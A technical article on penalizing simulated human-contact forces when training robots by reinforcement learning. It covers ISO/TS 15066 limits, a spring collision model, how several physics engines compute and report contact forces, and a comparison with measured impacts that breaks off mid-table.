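# Simulated Contact Forces as Human-Safety Costs in Robot Learning

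## Force limits for human contact and how a learning robot uses them

Robots that share a workspace with people sometimes touch them, by accident or because the task requires it. Engineers can train such robots in simulation, where collisions injure nobody, and discourage rough contact by penalizing the contact force the simulator computes. Contact force here means the push between two touching bodies, in newtons, perpendicular to the surface where they meet. This penalty, called a force cost, usually compares the simulated force with a limit on what a human body should bear. It protects a real person only to the extent that the simulated force resembles the force the person would feel.

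*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small robot arm, the UR3e, in the physics simulator PyBullet for handovers such as taking a screw from a person's open palm. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step of an attempt, a function called the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and returns a small displacement of the gripper. The simulator moves the arm, and a reward function scores the result. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.

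The reward in this case includes 500 points for reaching the object and a term for the force on the hand. Before weighting, the force term is 50 minus the contact force in newtons, so a touch of 10 N adds 40 points and a blow of 70 N subtracts 20. A policy rewarded only for reaching exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding the force term cut that to 13%, and further terms for smooth, well-paced motion cut it to 0.2%.

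### The force cost

A negative reward term like this one is a penalty whose strength depends on its weight. With the weights that Mulkana and colleagues settled on, a 200 N blow lasting one time step subtracts 300 points, while reaching the object adds 500. No rule forbids the blow, and reaching the object with one still scores higher than not reaching it. The policy learns to be gentle because reaching the object gently scores higher still.

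Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the task and the harm in separate accounts. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out the usual form, the constrained Markov decision process: alongside the reward there are one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost $c$ and a budget $d$, the training algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

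$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. Recent work on robot hands, such as *RBGA* (2026), uses the same formulation.

For contact force $F$ and limit $F_{\text{lim}}$, engineers usually write the cost in one of two ways. The indicator form counts the time steps on which the force is too high:

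$$c = 1 \text{ if } F > F_{\text{lim}}, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

The excess form measures by how much:

$$c = \max(0,\; F - F_{\text{lim}}) .$$

With a limit of 280 N, the indicator assigns the same cost to 281 N and 900 N. The excess form counts only the newtons above the limit, so it assigns costs of 1 and 620. This difference gives the training algorithm a direction for improvement, but any error in the size of the simulated force also passes directly into the cost. There are many variants. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), on pushing pegs into holes, squares the excess and starts applying the cost slightly below the limit. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) rewards a humanoid for keeping its contact force with a simulated partner between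 5 and 50 N.

The budget may be a poor safeguard when the cost stands for injury, because it caps only the expected total. As *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a policy can meet such a budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Suppose the cost takes the excess form, without discounting, and the budget is 1 N per attempt. A policy that goes 1 N over the limit for one step in every attempt meets the budget. So does a policy that stays under the limit in 99 attempts and goes 100 N over it for one step in the hundredth, when it presses on the person with 99 N more force than the first policy would. The total also depends on the simulation's time step. If an engineer adds the cost at every physics update and then halves the interval between updates, the same sustained press adds about twice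 as much to the total.

### Where the limits come from

Mulkana and colleagues chose 50 N as a threshold of discomfort. Industrial safety engineers usually start from ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), a technical specification that describes several ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. One of them, power and force limiting, permits contact with a moving robot as long as force and pressure (force divided by contact area) stay under a limit for the body region concerned.

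ISO's specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something else, from transient contact, in which the body part is free to recoil or retract. The limits for three body regions show how much this distinction matters. They come from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers containing a table that ISO adopted in TS 15066.

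| Body region | Quasi-static force | Transient force | Quasi-static peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | no higher limit | 110 N/cm² |

The table lists separate pressure limits for several spots in each region. The lowest for the hand is 190 N/cm², on the back of the non-dominant hand. A contact has to satisfy both the force and pressure limits, because a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a modest force, and a broad padded surface can exceed the force limit at a negligible pressure.

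DGUV's notes to the table give different origins for the pressure and force limits, although *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these constraints, describes both as pain thresholds. The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had apparently already reported pain by that point. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and refer to injuries below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for transient contact also comes from the literature, which reports factors of two or more.

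The physiological basis for these limits is not settled. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits in TS 15066 preliminary. Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings*, reviewed fifteen years of work on human–robot collisions and found too little demographic variety in the data behind such thresholds. A force cost that uses the 280 N limit is therefore uncertain even if the simulator computes contact forces accurately.

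The legal standing of the force limits has changed more than their values. In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its main standard for installing industrial robots. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of the new edition incorporates the power and force limiting methods of TS 15066 unchanged. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance, not requirements. The standard also excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so a researcher who trains a home robot with a 280 N limit is using a figure meant for industrial robots. Work on a successor to TS 15066, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety* project page.

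The definitions of quasi-static and transient contact don't clearly cover brief clamping. Many collaborative robots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a robot can trap a hand against a table and release it a moment later. The hand's inability to recoil suggests quasi-static contact, but the short duration suggests transient contact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification supports either reading, and the limit for a hand is 140 N under the first and 280 N under the second. DGUV's guidance sensibly uses both limits, comparing the brief peak in a clamping contact with the transient limit and the lasting force with the quasi-static one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) sets the limit for the back of the hand at 280 N for the first half second and 140 N afterwards. A force cost that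 follows this scheme needs both thresholds and must track how long the contact lasts.

### The two-mass spring model

TS 15066 converts a force limit in newtons into a limit on the robot's speed using a simple collision model, which Zanella and colleagues derive in full. In the model, the robot is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the human body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue is a spring of stiffness $k$ between them.

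Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that a body presents at the contact point in the direction of the impact. This can differ a lot from what a scale would show. The standard takes half the robot's moving mass plus its payload. A more exact calculation uses the arm's pose:

$$m_R = \frac{1}{u^\top J M^{-1} J^\top u} ,$$

where $u$ is the direction of impact, $M$ is the matrix of joint inertias, and $J$ is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. For one arm, made by Franka Emika, Kirschner and colleagues list 5.54 kg by the standard's rule and 2.9 kg by the pose-dependent formula. On the human side, Zanella and colleagues note that a forearm of about 1.4 kg counts as 2 kg, because some of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh of 9.8 kg counts as 75 kg, since a standing person's leg cannot get out of the way.

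When the two bodies meet, the spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the body part along. Compression is greatest at the instant when both move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum is the same before and after, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\, v .$$

Subtracting the kinetic energy at that instant from the robot's initial kinetic energy gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\, v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_R} + \frac1{m_H} .$$

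The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring pushing back with force $F$ stores energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, the highest contact force during the impact:

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k} .$$

One worked case will serve as a reference impact. A robot with an effective mass of 5 kg strikes a free hand at 0.5 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues take the hand's values from the annex of TS 15066: 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The reduced mass is $5 \times 0.6 / 5.6 \approx 0.54$ kg and the peak force is

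$$F = 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.536 \times 75\,000} \approx 100 \text{ N} .$$

The tissue compresses by 1.3 mm. The force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch, and the whole contact lasts about 8 milliseconds. At the peak, the spring holds only 0.067 J of the robot's 0.625 J of kinetic energy. The peak force of 100 N is well under the transient limit of 280 N, which the robot would reach at about 1.4 m/s. However, 100 N is twice the threshold that Mulkana and colleagues used. If the cost is the force in excess of the limit, the same impact has a cost of 0 under the transient limit and 50 under their threshold.

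The formula is easy to probe by changing one input at a time.

| Change to the reference impact | Reduced mass | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 kg | 100 N |
| Robot effective mass 15 kg | 0.58 kg | 104 N |
| Human effective mass 5.6 kg | 2.6 kg | 223 N |
| Hand clamped, unable to recoil | 5 kg | 306 N |
| Contact stiffness 300 N/mm | 0.54 kg | 200 N |
| Speed 1 m/s | 0.54 kg | 200 N |

Tripling the robot's mass hardly changes the force while the hand is free, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the lighter body. The mass that moves with the hand matters much more, and treating the struck body as a whole arm of 5.6 kg more than doubles the force. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) uses this arm mass with the same hand stiffness and the same 140 and 280 N limits, which it cites to the 2025 standard.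 A clamped hand corresponds to an infinite human mass, so $\mu$ equals the robot's mass and the reference impact exceeds the transient limit. The robot's mass then matters too, and at 15 kg the force would be 530 N.

The force peaks in 4 milliseconds, but Rustler and colleagues measured a median of 0.22 seconds between detecting a contact and bringing their arm to a full stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) likewise concludes that stopping after detection comes too late to reduce the first force peak much. That peak depends largely on the robot's speed and pose at first touch. A learned policy can control both, which makes it an attractive place to put a force limit.

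### What the model assumes

The model's spring is linear, so doubling the compression doubles the force, whereas real tissue tends to stiffen as it compresses. The model has one contact point, but a gripper may land on a hand with two fingers. The modeled robot is rigid, and its motors add no push during the impact.

The derivation above also leaves out damping. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limits severely conservative, partly because the standard assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues argue, in effect, that rebound is irrelevant because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound begins. The derivation supports this, since it ends at maximum compression, but it assumes that no energy is lost during compression. A damper's force is proportional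 to the speed of compression, which is highest at first contact, so light damping lowers the peak force and heavy damping can raise it.

Measured forces have been both higher and lower than the formula predicts. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a fixed measuring device fitted with a spring representing the hand, at speeds that the clamped version of the formula allows under the 280 N limit. When they calculated those speeds using the standard's rule for robot mass, the peak forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, depending on the arm and on where in its workspace the impact took place. They advise against using the formula for any dynamic contact with the hand. Rustler and colleagues found that the formula overestimated the force. For clamping impacts at 0.4 m/s, it gave 175 or 210 N, depending on how they computed the robot's mass, while their device recorded 98 N on average.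 They had padded the device with foam, and their correction for the foam raises the average to 117 N, with a standard deviation of 53 N.

Both sets of measurements concern a body part that cannot recoil, while the hand in the reference impact can. There is less evidence for free recoil. Rustler and colleagues hung up buckets of stones weighing 5.6 kg, struck them at 0.4 m/s, and used the swing to estimate a force of 126 N, assuming the contact lasted 20 milliseconds. The formula gives 190 N, and they read the difference as a safety margin. But 126 N is an average over the contact. If the force rose and fell like half a sine wave, as it does in the spring model, the peak would have been about 198 N, which leaves no margin. If the contact lasted 30 milliseconds instead, the peak would have been about 132 N, well below the formula's 190 N.

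The 100 N of the reference impact is useful as a benchmark, though it probably doesn't predict well what any particular hand would feel. Every input is explicit, so a simulator given the same inputs should return roughly the same force. The speed and the robot's effective mass should be easy to match, since they follow from a model of the arm that engineers usually have. The hand is harder. Mulkana and colleagues describe theirs as a flat plate with a mass of 0.5 kg and a friction coefficient of 1, and hold that the simulation can closely mimic a real hand as long as such properties are accurate. However, the formula uses stiffness rather than friction, and they give no stiffness for the hand, so it has to come from the simulator's own contact settings. Timing is also a problem, because at 60 updates per second, one time step is twice as long as the entire reference contact. Finally, the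 limit applies to a smoothed signal, since DGUV's test procedure filters out everything above about 100 Hz, whereas a raw simulated force can contain spikes that last a single step.

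## How physics engines compute a contact force

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that moves bodies according to the laws of mechanics. At each time step, it finds the bodies that touch, computes the forces that keep them apart, and moves everything accordingly. Engines compute contact forces mainly to get the motion right, and the motion can look convincing even when the peak force is wrong by a factor of four.

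A physics engine first runs collision detection, which returns a list of contacts. Each contact has a position, a direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and a signed distance that turns negative when the bodies overlap. The depth of the overlap is called the penetration. This step can already introduce errors. MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement learning, replaces every mesh with its convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping around it would take, according to the *Computation* chapter of its documentation. If a person's hand is a single mesh, the hull fills the space between thumb and fingers, and the engine can register a contact when a gripper enters that space without touching the hand. Building the hand from several convex pieces avoids this. NVIDIA's PhysX engine creates contact points slightly before the surfaces meet, as soon as two shapes come closer than a set distance,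 according to *Advanced Collision Detection* in NVIDIA's documentation.

The engines differ most in the next step, turning this list into forces. Soft contact lets bodies overlap and pushes them apart gradually. Hard contact is meant to prevent the overlap, usually by applying an impulse (force multiplied by time) within a single time step. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) describes MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake as using three distinct strategies. PhysX is closest to Bullet.

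In the reference impact from the previous section, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg strikes a free 0.6 kg hand at 0.5 m/s, and the spring formula predicts a peak force of 100 N. The engine figures below are idealised estimates for the same impact, calculated by hand from each engine's contact law. They assume a single contact point and contact that begins exactly at the start of a time step. Results from a real simulation would scatter around these estimates.

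### MuJoCo

For every contact, MuJoCo defines a reference acceleration, the acceleration with which the bodies ought to separate. If $x$ is the penetration and $\dot x$ the speed at which it grows, then

$$a_{\text{ref}} = b\,\dot x + k\,x .$$

This looks like a spring and damper, but it produces an acceleration rather than a force, and $k$ has units of 1/s². A second parameter, the impedance $d$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the contact enforces this acceleration. The bodies' actual acceleration comes out as roughly

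$$a = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_0 ,$$

where $a_0$ is the acceleration they would have had with no contact force.

To get there, the solver minimises a convex cost, meaning one with a single lowest value. The cost penalises two things: departures from the motion the bodies would have had without contact, and departures from the reference acceleration. The second penalty is weaker the larger the regularizer

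$$R = \frac{1-d}{d}\,A .$$

$A$ is the inverse of the effective mass that the contact has to move. For two free bodies it equals $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the reduced mass, 0.54 kg in the reference impact. For a single contact the solution is

$$f = \frac{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}{A + R} = d\,\mu\,(a_{\text{ref}} - a_0) .$$

The force is therefore a mass multiplied by a prescribed acceleration. (MuJoCo estimates $A$ from the model's initial pose, which can be inaccurate for a long arm. The estimate enters only through $R$, which is 5 to 11% of $A$ at the default settings, so the force doesn't suffer much.)

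Users rarely set $b$ and $k$ directly. The modelling chapter of the documentation gives two default settings, `solref = "0.02 1"` and `solimp = "0.9 0.95 0.001 0.5 2"`. The `solref` pair is a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds and a damping ratio of 1, the value at which an oscillator returns to rest fastest without overshooting. The `solimp` numbers raise the impedance from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at a penetration of 1 mm. MuJoCo then converts them:

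$$b = \frac{2}{d_w T}, \qquad k = \frac{d(x)}{d_w^2\,T^2 \zeta^2},$$

with $d_w = 0.95$ and damping ratio $\zeta = 1$. Putting these into the force law, and ignoring the small variation in $d$, gives

$$f \approx \mu\left(\frac{2\dot x}{T} + \frac{x}{T^2}\right).$$

The contact stiffness in this expression is $\mu/T^2$, which is about 1.3 N/mm in the reference impact, compared with 75 N/mm in the spring formula. If the robot clamps the same hand, the reduced mass rises to 5 kg and the stiffness to 12.5 N/mm, although the tissue has not changed. The default stiffness therefore scales with the masses involved and is not a material property. Acosta and colleagues accordingly list MuJoCo's stiffness in N/(kg m), and Drake's and Bullet's in N/m. The scaling is deliberate. According to Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, Genesis, a simulator that uses the same formulation, scales its constraints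 by inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. The scaling also keeps the simulation stable without tuning for each object, and it makes a mug and a heavy crate both sink about 0.4 mm into the floor at the default settings.

With these defaults, the reference impact produces a peak force of about 25 N, a quarter of what the spring formula gives. The force is highest at first touch because the damper responds to speed, whereas the spring's force builds up over 4 milliseconds. The bodies overlap by up to 3.7 mm, nearly three times the compression of the spring, and the contact lasts about 40 milliseconds instead of 8.

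The time constant affects the peak force here far more than $R$ does. Pushing the impedance close to 1 reduces $R$ almost to zero but raises the peak only from 25 to 27 N. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet et al., 2023), a comparison of contact solvers, argues that MuJoCo's choice of $R$ has no physical justification and serves to make the problem easier to solve. The justification for soft contacts in MuJoCo's documentation is that all real materials deform, which is true but does not support any particular amount of deformation.

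Shortening the time constant to 5 milliseconds brings the peak to about 101 N, which is about right for the unclamped hand, but the same setting gives about 950 N when the hand is clamped, compared with 306 N from the spring formula. Force grows with the square root of the reduced mass in the spring formula but with the reduced mass itself in MuJoCo's law, so a setting that is right for one mass is wrong for others. The default 20 milliseconds gives 237 N for the clamped hand, which is somewhat low, and 711 N if the clamping robot's effective mass is 15 kg, where the spring formula gives 530 N. The default can therefore understate the force of a light impact fourfold and overstate that of a heavy one.

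MuJoCo also has a "direct" format, which its documentation recommends for matching a simulation to data. This format takes stiffness per unit of mass. To represent 75 N/mm, an engineer would enter about 140,000 for the free hand and 15,000 for the clamped one, so no single value is correct for a hand that is sometimes free and sometimes clamped.

Two further rules can change the time constant without the engineer noticing. When two shapes have equal priority but different time constants, MuJoCo averages the time constants. If a hand is set to 5 milliseconds and the gripper touching it is left at 20, the contact uses 12.5 milliseconds and the force peaks at about 41 N. MuJoCo also keeps the time constant at or above twice the time step, unless the user turns this safeguard off. At 60 steps per second, the minimum is 33 milliseconds and the reference peak falls to about 15 N.

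Other engines have adopted these conventions. Newton, a newer engine that can use MuJoCo as its solver, defaults to the same 0.02 and 1.0 when either the stiffness or the damping is zero or negative, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*. Genesis sets a default lower bound of 10 milliseconds on the time constant, which would give a reference peak of about 50 N.

### PhysX

PhysX uses hard contact by default. Its solver looks for an impulse that leaves the two bodies no longer approaching each other at the end of the step. In the reference impact, the robot and the hand have to reach a common speed, which takes an impulse of

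$$\mu v = 0.536 \times 0.5 \approx 0.27 \text{ N s}.$$

To report a force, the software divides this impulse by the time step $h$. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Problems about contact sensor* gives this rule. The peak force is then $\mu v / h$, which is 16 N for a time step of 1/60 s, 67 N for 4 milliseconds and 268 N for 1 millisecond.

The impulse itself is right. The spring in the two-mass model has also transferred 0.27 N s by the moment of greatest compression. (If the hand then rebounds, the total is larger, up to twice as much for a perfectly elastic contact. PhysX can model this with a restitution coefficient, the ratio of the speeds after and before impact.) But a peak force depends on how long the transfer takes, and a hard contact has no duration of its own, so the time step stands in for it. The result matches the spring formula only when

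$$h = \sqrt{\mu/k} \approx 2.7 \text{ ms},$$

where $k$ is the hand's 75 N/mm. With longer steps, a nominally rigid simulation understates the force on soft tissue, and with shorter steps it overstates it. The example code in NVIDIA's *Simulation* uses 1/60 s, which puts the reading at about a sixth of the reference value.

Engineers check a simulation by shortening the time step until the results stop changing. The motion after a hard impact converges this way, but the peak force doubles each time the step is halved and never converges.

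The solver also has to separate bodies that already overlap, perhaps because a training episode started with the gripper slightly inside the hand. By default, PhysX makes four position iterations and one velocity iteration. The position iterations add a push that reduces the overlap, and the velocity iterations then solve the contact again, mostly without that push. If the solver tries to remove a 1 mm overlap between the hand and gripper within a 1-millisecond step, they have to separate at 1 m/s, which takes a force of 536 N if they start at rest. That force would be a contact artifact, meaning a solver response with no physical cause. How much of it appears in the reported impulse may depend on how the two sets of iterations share the correction.

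A cap on separation speed limits this. Unity, a game engine that uses PhysX, exposes the cap as *Rigidbody.maxDepenetrationVelocity*, the maximum velocity of a body moving out of a penetrating state. A cap of 0.1 m/s would reduce the 536 N to 54 N, but the overlap would last longer. The cap would not change the 16, 67 or 268 N of the reference impact, because those forces come from stopping the approach.

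One of PhysX's solvers, Temporal Gauss-Seidel, follows a contact more finely by splitting each step into as many substeps as there are position iterations. NVIDIA recommends it for most uses. With four iterations, the impact may happen within a quarter of the step. However, if the software divides the impulse by the whole step, the reading is still 16 N at a step of 1/60 s.

The other option is a compliant contact, which NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* describes as an implicit spring and damper at each contact point. Engineers turn it on by giving the material a negative restitution. By default, the spring's stiffness is in newtons per metre, so an engineer can enter 75 N/mm directly, and the value stays the same whether the hand is free or clamped. An optional flag turns it into an acceleration spring, which ignores mass, so the effective stiffness again depends on whether the hand is free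 or clamped, as in MuJoCo. The collision detector also affects the stiffness, because every contact point gets its own spring. If it reports four points where a flat gripper meets the hand, the combined stiffness is 300 N/mm and the reference peak doubles to 200 N. NVIDIA says the feature works best when the number and positions of contact points stay fairly constant.

### Bullet

Bullet began as an engine for computer graphics. Mulkana and colleagues used its Python version, PyBullet. Bullet treats contacts as rigid and uses projected Gauss-Seidel, a method PhysX also offers. The solver visits the contacts one at a time, sets each impulse to the value that would be right if the other impulses stayed fixed, and then repeats the sweep.

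With a single contact between two free bodies, one sweep is enough, and the reference impact gives the same 16, 67 and 268 N as before. Clamping is harder because two contacts depend on each other. Suppose the robot presses the 0.6 kg hand onto a table. The gripper's push on the hand has to equal the table's push, and together they have to stop the 5 kg robot, which takes 2.5 N s. On its first sweep, the solver treats the hand as free and finds only 0.27 N s. It then passes this to the table contact, returns to the gripper, and adds a little more. After $n$ sweeps, the gripper's impulse is

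$$2.5 \times \left(1 - 0.893^{\,n}\right) \text{ N s},$$

where 0.893 is the robot's share of the total mass, 5/5.6. Four sweeps reach 36% of the correct impulse, ten reach 68%, and fifty more than 99%. At 1/60 s, stopping after four sweeps gives a reading of 55 N instead of 150 N. Solvers often save work by starting from the previous step's forces, but that helps little in the first step of an impact, when there is no earlier gripper force to start from.

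Le Lidec and colleagues found the same weakness in a more extreme case. They stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1-gram cube, and the solvers that work contact by contact failed to reach an accurate solution, while solvers that treat all contacts together succeeded. Accuracy improved as the masses became more equal. A robot arm pressing on a finger is a far milder case, but it also has a heavy body on top trapping a lighter one.

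Acosta and colleagues note that Bullet's solver, unlike Drake's and MuJoCo's, may stop after a fixed number of iterations with whatever solution it has. Bullet then relies on Baumgarte stabilization, a spring-damper correction that pushes overlapping bodies apart over the following steps. The simulation therefore applies the unresolved part of the impact later, combined with a correction for the overlap it caused. This correction also depends on the time step. Le Lidec and colleagues describe its usual form as an added separation speed proportional to the overlap divided by the time step. If it removes a fifth of a 1 mm overlap in each 1 ms step, the free hand receives a push of about 107 N, more than the reference impact.

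Bullet accepts a contact stiffness in N/m and a damping value. Setting them replaces the rigid contact with a compliant one, and the peak force should then depend on those values as well as on the time step.

### Drake

Drake, an engine written for robotics, starts from the material. Its contact force is an explicit function of the penetration and its rate of change:

$$f = k\,(1 + b\,\dot x)\,x ,$$

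with the force set to zero whenever the formula would make it negative. The stiffness $k$ is in newtons per metre and stays the same whatever the masses. The dissipation $b$ is in seconds per metre. It raises the force while the bodies approach and lowers it while they separate, which is how the contact loses energy. Since $x$ multiplies the whole expression, the force starts from zero at first touch, avoiding the jump that MuJoCo's damper produces.

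With $k$ = 75 N/mm and $b$ = 0, this is the spring of the two-mass model, and the peak is 100 N. Acosta and colleagues searched values of $b$ from 0 to 2 s/m when fitting the engine to one of their experiments. Over that range, the reference peak stays between about 95 and 100 N, because the extra force from damping nearly offsets the loss of spring force from reduced compression.

These figures assume very short time steps. A stiff spring is difficult to simulate because the force changes so much within one step. With a step of 1/60 s, the robot travels 8.3 mm per step, and a 75 N/mm spring compressed by that much would push back with 625 N. Implicit methods of the kind Drake uses avoid this instability by computing the force from the position at the end of the step, but they also lower the peak force. For the reference impact with $b$ = 0, a simple version of this method gives 16 N at 1/60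 s, 46 N at 4 milliseconds and 76 N at 1 millisecond. The error shrinks as the step shortens, so the usual convergence check works here, unlike for the peak of a hard contact. But at 60 steps per second, a correct material stiffness doesn't help, because the result is the same 16 N that a perfectly rigid hand would give.

The table lists the estimates for all four engines, with a clamped hand for comparison. The clamped values assume the solver has converged.

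| Contact law | Free hand, 1/60 s | Free hand, 4 ms | Free hand, 1 ms | Clamped hand, 4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring formula (no time step) | 100 N | 100 N | 100 N | 306 N |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 15 N | 25 N | 25 N | 237 N |
| Hard contact (PhysX, Bullet) | 16 N | 67 N | 268 N | 625 N |
| 75 N/mm spring, force taken at end of step (Drake, PhysX compliant) | 16 N | 46 N | 76 N | 217 N |

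The free-hand impact should violate a force cost that uses the 50 N threshold of Mulkana and colleagues. But at a time step of 1/60 s, the computed force does not exceed 50 N in any of these engines, and with MuJoCo's defaults it does not exceed 50 N at any time step in the table. In a rigid engine, shortening the step to 1 millisecond raises the computed force for the same impact to five times the threshold.

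The force in a sustained press depends much less on these details. Once the robot and a clamped hand have come to rest, the contact force must balance the push from the motors, so an arm pushing with 100 N produces a contact force of 100 N in any engine whose solver converges. The contact stiffness then affects how deep the gripper sinks but not how hard it presses. Stiffness does affect the force if the robot is commanded to hold a position inside the hand, because its motors push harder the further they are from their target. If the arm's controller acts like a spring of 10 N/mm and its target is 10 mm below the skin, a rigid hand receives 100 N and a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm receives about 88 N.

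### From the solver to the force cost

The sensor interface between the physics engine and the reward function can change the value of a contact force, even if the engine computed it accurately.

A learned policy usually acts less often than the physics updates, perhaps every 20 milliseconds. If the software averages the force over that interval, the reference pulse with its full rebound becomes 27 N. Some engines average by design. MuJoCo added a "discrete" integrator in September 2026 that computes the whole step at once, and its acceleration and force sensors report averages over one time step. Averaging is useful with hard contacts because it relies on the impulse, which is still correct. Averaged over a fixed 10-millisecond window, the hard-contact reading is 27 N whether the time step is 1 or 5 milliseconds, but it is no longer the peak force.

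The opposite problem arises when the software reads only the latest force value when the policy acts. The spring contact lasts 8.4 milliseconds, so sampling every 20 milliseconds has a 42% chance of detecting it and a 28% chance of recording more than half the peak force. Blows that are missed add nothing to the safety cost. MuJoCo's softer default contact lasts long enough that every blow is detected, but the first reading could be anywhere from 25 N down to about 5 N.

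In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, a contact sensor updates at a chosen period, or at every simulation step if the period is zero. The example in Isaac Lab's *Contact Sensor* uses zero and keeps a history of six readings, from which a force cost can take the largest. Six readings cover 30 milliseconds when the physics runs at 5-millisecond steps, which is enough for a policy that acts every 20 milliseconds. At 1-millisecond steps they cover only 6 milliseconds, and most blows would fall outside that window. In Isaac Sim, the simulator underneath Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's *Isaac Read Contact Sensor Node* returns the sensor's sampled measurement by default, and the latest value from the physics only if the user requests it.

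Converting an impulse to a force means dividing it by the physics time step, and it is easy to use the wrong value. In the forum thread on contact sensors, the first answer identified a "time" field in the sensor data as the time step, but a later correction said it was the clock time since the start of the simulation. Another easy mistake is to divide by the policy's interval instead of the physics step. With a 5-millisecond physics step and a 20-millisecond policy interval, every force would be a quarter of its correct value.

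When two bodies touch at several points, only the total force is worth comparing with a force limit. MuJoCo can return up to eight contacts for a pair of boxes. If a flat gripper presses on the hand with 100 N through four points, each may carry 25 N, and a cost that checks each point separately against a 50 N threshold will miss the excess force. The division of force between points is also partly arbitrary. Le Lidec and colleagues show that many combinations of contact forces can produce the same motion, and that the solver's numerical method determines which combination it returns.

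Isaac Lab's source code defines the net force on a body as the vector sum of the normal contact forces acting on it, so opposing forces can cancel. If two fingers each press on a hand with 100 N from opposite sides, the net force is zero. The same happens when a gripper presses the hand onto a table, since the table pushes back equally hard. According to NVIDIA's reference pages, the Isaac Sim routine that adds up these forces includes contacts with the static world, such as a fixed table. Genesis World's *Contact and force sensors* likewise describes its contact force sensor as returning the net force on a link. A cost based on the net force on the hand could therefore miss clamping, for which the limits in TS 15066 are lowest. Isaac Lab's force matrix reports the forces from selected objects separately, which avoids the cancellation if the gripper's fingers are listed individually.

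An unconverged solver can be detected, though not from the force reading itself. PhysX can report the solver's remaining error. MuJoCo can recompute the forces from the resulting motion after each step and record any discrepancy, which grows when the solver has stopped too early. A researcher who trains with a force cost could log either quantity during clamping contacts and discard readings where it is large.

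## Simulated impacts compared with measured ones

The forces in the previous section follow from each engine's contact law for one idealised impact. Researchers can check a simulated impact against a real one by recording how the bodies move and comparing the motion, or by putting a sensor at the contact and comparing the forces. Most published tests compare motion, although a force cost depends on the force.

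### Cube tosses and robot jumps

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared the simulators MuJoCo, PyBullet and V-REP with motion-capture recordings of a robot arm. The simulators reproduced the arm's movement well, but not its interactions with objects. In 2021, Acosta and colleagues tested impacts specifically, using recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm, 0.37 kg acrylic cube onto a wooden table and 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot.

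Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet each simulated the tosses, starting from the recorded positions and velocities. An optimiser then adjusted each engine's stiffness, damping and friction to bring the simulated paths as close as possible to the real ones. The measure of fit combined errors in position and orientation over the whole toss.

| Engine | Position error (cube widths) | Rotation error | Fitted stiffness | Fitted friction |
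|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 10,800 N/m | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 1,800 N/m | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 3,300 N/(kg m) | 0.22 |

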